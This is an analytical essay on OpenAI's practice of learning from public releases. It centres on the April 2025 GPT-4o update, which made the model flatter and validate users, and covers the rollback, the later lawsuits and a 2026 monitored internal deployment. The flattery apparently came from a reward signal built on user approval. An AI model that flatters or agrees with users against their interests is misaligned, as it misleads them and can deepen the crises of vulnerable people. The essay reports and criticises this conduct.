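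Turley favors early release because nobody can predict everything a model can do or what people will want from it. OpenAI's staff misjudged ChatGPT. Sutskever's test was disappointing, and staff forecasts were too low. A company has to release a product to learn its real use-case distribution, meaning the mix of tasks people actually bring to it. Those tasks also expose the model's failures. If updates are frequent and easy to withdraw, each one matters less, so the company can release sooner.

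Turley calls learning from public release "contact with reality", but Chen was the one who explicitly linked it to safety, on OpenAI's podcast. He said feedback had become "an integral part of safety", that deliberating "in a vacuum" was no substitute for it, and that reverting a bad release was fine. Turley came close to the same claim when he told Rachitsky that contact with reality was important for more than finding use cases.

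The claim that public release teaches product lessons has good support. Turley expected ChatGPT to be strictly useful and was surprised when people used it for fun. He expected people to use the image generator OpenAI added in 2025 for jokes and memes, but they surprised him by using it to plan home renovations and illustrate slides. He had always thought of ChatGPT as a work tool and didn't notice until 2025 how many people were asking it for advice about their lives.

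The launch is much weaker evidence for safety lessons than for product lessons. OpenAI's staff misjudged how popular ChatGPT would be, but the launch post had already listed many of its faults. Public use did show how often those faults occurred and how much they mattered. Turley and Chen need a different example to show that release uncovers dangers that testing misses.

### Where Turley would go slowly

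Turley is known at OpenAI for asking whether a project is "maximally accelerated", but he doesn't want to release everything early. He told Rachitsky that safety is one area where the company has an "immense amount of process". Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, one at the limit of what AI can do, he wants red teaming, input from outsiders and a system card, which describes the model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them. He wants this because the stakes are already high, and because OpenAI needs to practise now for more powerful models, when it will depend on the process.

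He made a similar distinction on the podcast. He said that thinking about the worst case is right for questions like whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon, but that where the stakes are lower, it leads a company to block many valuable uses. The full transcript doesn't name the speakers, but Chen then offered to "piggyback off Nick's answer", which confirms that the argument is Turley's.

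Turley's example is photographs of faces. When OpenAI first let users upload images to ChatGPT, the team debated whether to grey out every face before the image reached the model. This would have reduced the risk that the model would draw conclusions about people from their faces or generate cruel comments about them, but it would also have stopped users from asking about a haircut or make-up. Turley preferred to allow faces, study where the feature fell short or did harm, and then correct it. He said OpenAI had been more conservative when he joined, perhaps for good reason, and had since learned how many good uses an arbitrary restriction prevents.

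Turley is probably right that greying out every face was too crude. But the person in a photo is often not the person using ChatGPT. A user who gets bad haircut advice will complain, but one who uploads a picture of a stranger and gets a confident guess about her character may be delighted, and the stranger will never know. OpenAI would have to look for that kind of harm, because nobody would report it.

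Turley's rule is also in tension with his main argument. To decide whether a feature needs worst-case thinking, a company has to know roughly how much harm the feature could do. If people can't tell in advance what a model will do or how others will use it, they will sometimes misjudge that harm too.

### The flattering update of April 2025

Both men cite an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI explained what happened in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin" but was much happier with the second, which reminded him of a good engineering report on an outage.

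OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described how the company had checked the update before releasing it to everyone.

| Check before release | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions | Users seemed to like it |
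| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The fault came partly from user feedback. By 2025 OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined several signals, such as whether answers were correct, safe and helpful. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably rewarded flattery. Together with other changes, it weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone.

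OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to offer some models to volunteers first. Turley told Rachitsky that OpenAI now measures sycophancy at every release and that GPT-5 had improved on it.

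Chen's account on the podcast is more reassuring, and neither he nor Turley mentioned the testers. Chen said only a small fraction of heavy users had noticed the problem and that OpenAI had caught it "fairly early". Turley called the episode important learning and said he was proud of how the company had acted.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for its November 2025 investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which reports that Turley was overseeing the update. In the A/B test, users of the winning version were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that version was too eager to validate people, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on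 testing. Both accounts could just about be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the warning is much clearer in the newspaper's account.

This was partly learning by release, but mostly a warning missed before release. Release showed OpenAI how bad the problem was, and the company says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But OpenAI could have learned that models flatter people without a release to 500 million weekly users. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, the rival laboratory Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged flattery.

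Before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, the doubters inside OpenAI were wrong and the public's enthusiasm was a better guide. In the April 2025 episode, however, the doubters were right, and enthusiastic test users misled the company. Contact with users was useful both times, but it made sense to take their approval at face value only in 2022.

The episode is now part of a larger legal fight. OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits on 1 December 2026, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Lawyers expected more lawsuits, and the litigation could last years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Eight state attorneys general sued separately in October, citing sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users and made them dependent (Bernard and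 Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Who pays for the lesson?

The lawsuits raise the objection that when a company learns by release, its users bear the harm. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families, attacks OpenAI's strategy of "releasing powerful AI products to the public and learning from what happens".

Turley replies that holding back also deprives people of help. He told Rachitsky that most technology companies avoid risky uses such as medical questions once they reach a certain size. He would rather consult experts, find out where the model fails and improve it. If someone asks whether to leave a boyfriend, he wants ChatGPT to help the person think it through without giving the answer.

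This is a good reason to offer such help, but it doesn't explain why the people seeking it should be the first to try each new version. In November 2022 OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and promised nothing, but by April 2025 it was changing the default model for hundreds of millions of people, and it admits that its release notes told them too little. The volunteer phase OpenAI has since proposed is a better answer than anything Turley said, because the company would get feedback from people who had agreed to take part.

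Another difficulty is that some harms are slow or hidden. OpenAI heard about the April update within days because its most vocal users hated being flattered, but the people most at risk liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that Altman and other leaders had been getting strange emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for things like fraud, but not for signs of psychological distress. By Altman's account, the version it went back to in April was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

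Defenders of early release can point out that wide use can reveal problems too rare to show up in small tests. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI studied a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 1,000 people would include fewer than one such person, and a test with 10,000 about seven, so a small trial would probably miss the problem. A product with 800 million users would have about 560,000 such people, though the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. But wide release reveals these problems only if the company looks for them, and OpenAI started looking late.

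OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In 2020 its policy researchers worried about people who had grown attached to Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's models. One of them, Gretchen Krueger, tested the technology with questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the newspaper that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This lesson also came from release, since Replika was a product people were already using. OpenAI had the lesson five years before the April update but hadn't built it into its release checks.

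OpenAI can restore an old model in a day, but it can't undo a death or recall instructions for a weapon. Turley accepts this for bioweapons, so he wants worst-case thinking there. Flattery was harder to classify. Some of OpenAI's expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, which sounds low-stakes, and the safety checks that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. The company has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". If that is right, being able to roll back an update lowers the stakes by less than Turley suggested.

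### The race and OpenAI's safety culture

Turley's argument also leaves out how a launch affects competitors. In the system card for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was worried about racing, in which companies lower their safety standards to keep up with one another. It had asked expert forecasters how to release the model without making this worse, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising it more quietly would help. OpenAI had already spent months testing GPT-4, but it released the model without the further delay.

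In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner argued that the ChatGPT launch had pushed other companies to hurry and had drowned out the more cautious message of the GPT-4 system card. Toner was an OpenAI director at the time. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs in a later lawsuit allege that OpenAI itself came under this pressure and squeezed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to beat Google by one day.

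The best reply is that somebody else would soon have released a similar chatbot, since Google already had one. In that case, OpenAI only made the race start sooner. This is plausible, but it isn't Turley's argument. He says that a company can correct its mistakes after release, but withdrawing ChatGPT in January 2023 would not have stopped Google from rushing to compete.

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, criticized the company's priorities when he resigned in May 2024, writing that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Turley's remark about an immense amount of process is a fair answer to the idea that nobody at OpenAI takes safety seriously, but the process he describes is for frontier models. The April 2025 update went through a weaker process, and OpenAI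 put the product numbers first.

OpenAI's incentives are also more complicated than Turley makes them sound. He said on OpenAI's podcast that the company doesn't try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT, and that it watches whether they return months later. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. He didn't contradict himself, because daily users and time spent are different measures. But the sycophantic version had also looked so good because people came back every day.

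Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects to the company's account of its history. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, OpenAI said it had once expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden leap, and had therefore treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". It now expects gradual progress and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Brundage, who worked on the release of GPT-2, says that release already followed this approach, because OpenAI published the model in stages. He also thought the new account favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported.

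Brundage has the stronger argument. The staged release of GPT-2 was cautious and still gave OpenAI time to learn between steps, so caution and learning from use are compatible. But OpenAI also leaves room for restraint in the same post, saying that it may limit some models to trusted users or controlled settings and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

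### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI has since moved further in that direction. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI gave some of its own staff access to the model and monitored its behavior. It found failures that its tests had missed, paused access, used the failures to build new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. OpenAI said the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

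As in 2022, OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. But this time the people finding the problems were employees under monitoring, and the company could stop the experiment before any customer used the model. OpenAI calls this deployment, though it is very different from putting a chatbot on a free web page without a waitlist.

The narrower version suits late 2026 better, when laboratories are keeping stronger models unreleased and some models have severe ratings for cyber risk. If a model can break into computer systems, the first serious failure after a public release may do too much harm to justify what it teaches. A model used only inside a company can also do damage. Internal use also can't show how the public will use a model, which is what Turley most wanted to learn from ChatGPT, because a few monitored employees will use it differently. OpenAI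 will still have to widen access to learn that, and it wrote in its July post that it intends to do so only after testing the fixes.
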